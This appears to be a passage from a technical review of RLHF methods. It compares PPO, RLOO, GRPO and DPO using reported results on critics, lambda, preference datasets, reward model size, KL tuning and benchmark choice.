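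PPO may also have failed because an inaccurate critic biased it toward stopping early, which can happen when $\lambda$ is below 1. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but it is consistent with the answer lengths. On the dialogues, the PPO-trained LLaMA model's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for Vanilla PG and 47.2 for REINFORCE. GPT-4's usual preference for longer answers would have widened the performance gap.

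Several tricks don't apply to RLOO, because it has no critic to initialize or warm up and no value loss to clip. The advantages for each prompt already average zero, so there is less reason to subtract a batch mean. The balance between the score and the KL penalty matters as much as before, since both are still part of the reward. A pretraining mix could still help, because removing the critic doesn't prevent forgetting.

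Later results suggest that critics can be useful. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on competition maths, PPO with a pretrained critic beat GRPO. It worked best with a policy $\lambda$ slightly below 1, the opposite of the result in *Back to Basics*. This suggests that accepting some bias can be worthwhile when the critic is good.

Ivison and colleagues also got much better results from PPO, relative to DPO, than *Back to Basics* did. They started the critic from the reward model and trained on a subset of the same dialogue data. PPO averaged 57.9 across their benchmarks and DPO 57.8, whereas in *Back to Basics* PPO trailed DPO by 10 and 30 points on dialogues. The evaluations differ, but the PPO runs in *Back to Basics* were probably far from the best PPO can do. Neither paper compares RLOO with PPO that has a carefully trained critic, so how the two compare on chat remains open.

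### Preference data, reward models and prompts

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues measured how much the algorithm matters compared with the rest of the setup. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and evaluated each model on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The SFT model averaged 56.8. The table shows one change of each kind:

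| Component | Change | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | from HH to UltraFeedback, with DPO | 58.1 | 61.0 |
| Algorithm | from DPO to PPO, on UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Reward model | from 13 to 70 billion parameters | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| Prompts | more maths and coding prompts | 62.8 | 62.4 |

Preference data made the biggest difference. UltraFeedback, whose comparisons come from GPT-4's ratings, beat HH with less than half as many examples. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The lowest average came from training on a set of votes by Chatbot Arena users, which reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1.

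Even the method of choosing the preferred answer affected DPO's score. UltraFeedback gives each answer an overall rating and separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness. Using the average of the separate ratings instead of the overall rating raised the score from 60.3 to 61.0, a gain of 0.7 points, which equals PPO's average advantage over DPO across five datasets.

Some effects were larger on individual skills than on average. PPO was better than DPO by 2.9 points on coding and 2.3 on safety, but worse by 2.5 on truthfulness. The 70-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 53 to 58 percent, and had little effect elsewhere. When the training prompts also came from GSM8K, accuracy reached 62 percent. But the broader mix of maths and coding prompts lowered the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy from 65.8 to 58.9.

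These comparisons show roughly how large the effects are in PPO runs that work. The loss of 0.6 points from sampling larger batches was as large as the gain from a reward model with five times as many parameters. However, the comparisons don't measure individual PPO tricks, and a run that collapses can lose far more than a better dataset would gain.

Ivison and colleagues' PPO settings also bear on the disputes. They whitened the advantages but did not normalize or whiten the rewards, and found training robust to reward models with very different score ranges. The KL coefficient $\beta$ needed more careful tuning. Performance dropped sharply at small $\beta$ with the 13-billion-parameter reward model, but not with the larger one. They settled on 0.05 for the smaller model and 0.0325 for the larger.

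The choice of benchmark can change which setting looks best. During training for three passes over the prompts, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which GPT-4 judges, kept rising. Accuracy on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, peaked after half a pass, and GSM8K accuracy peaked after one.
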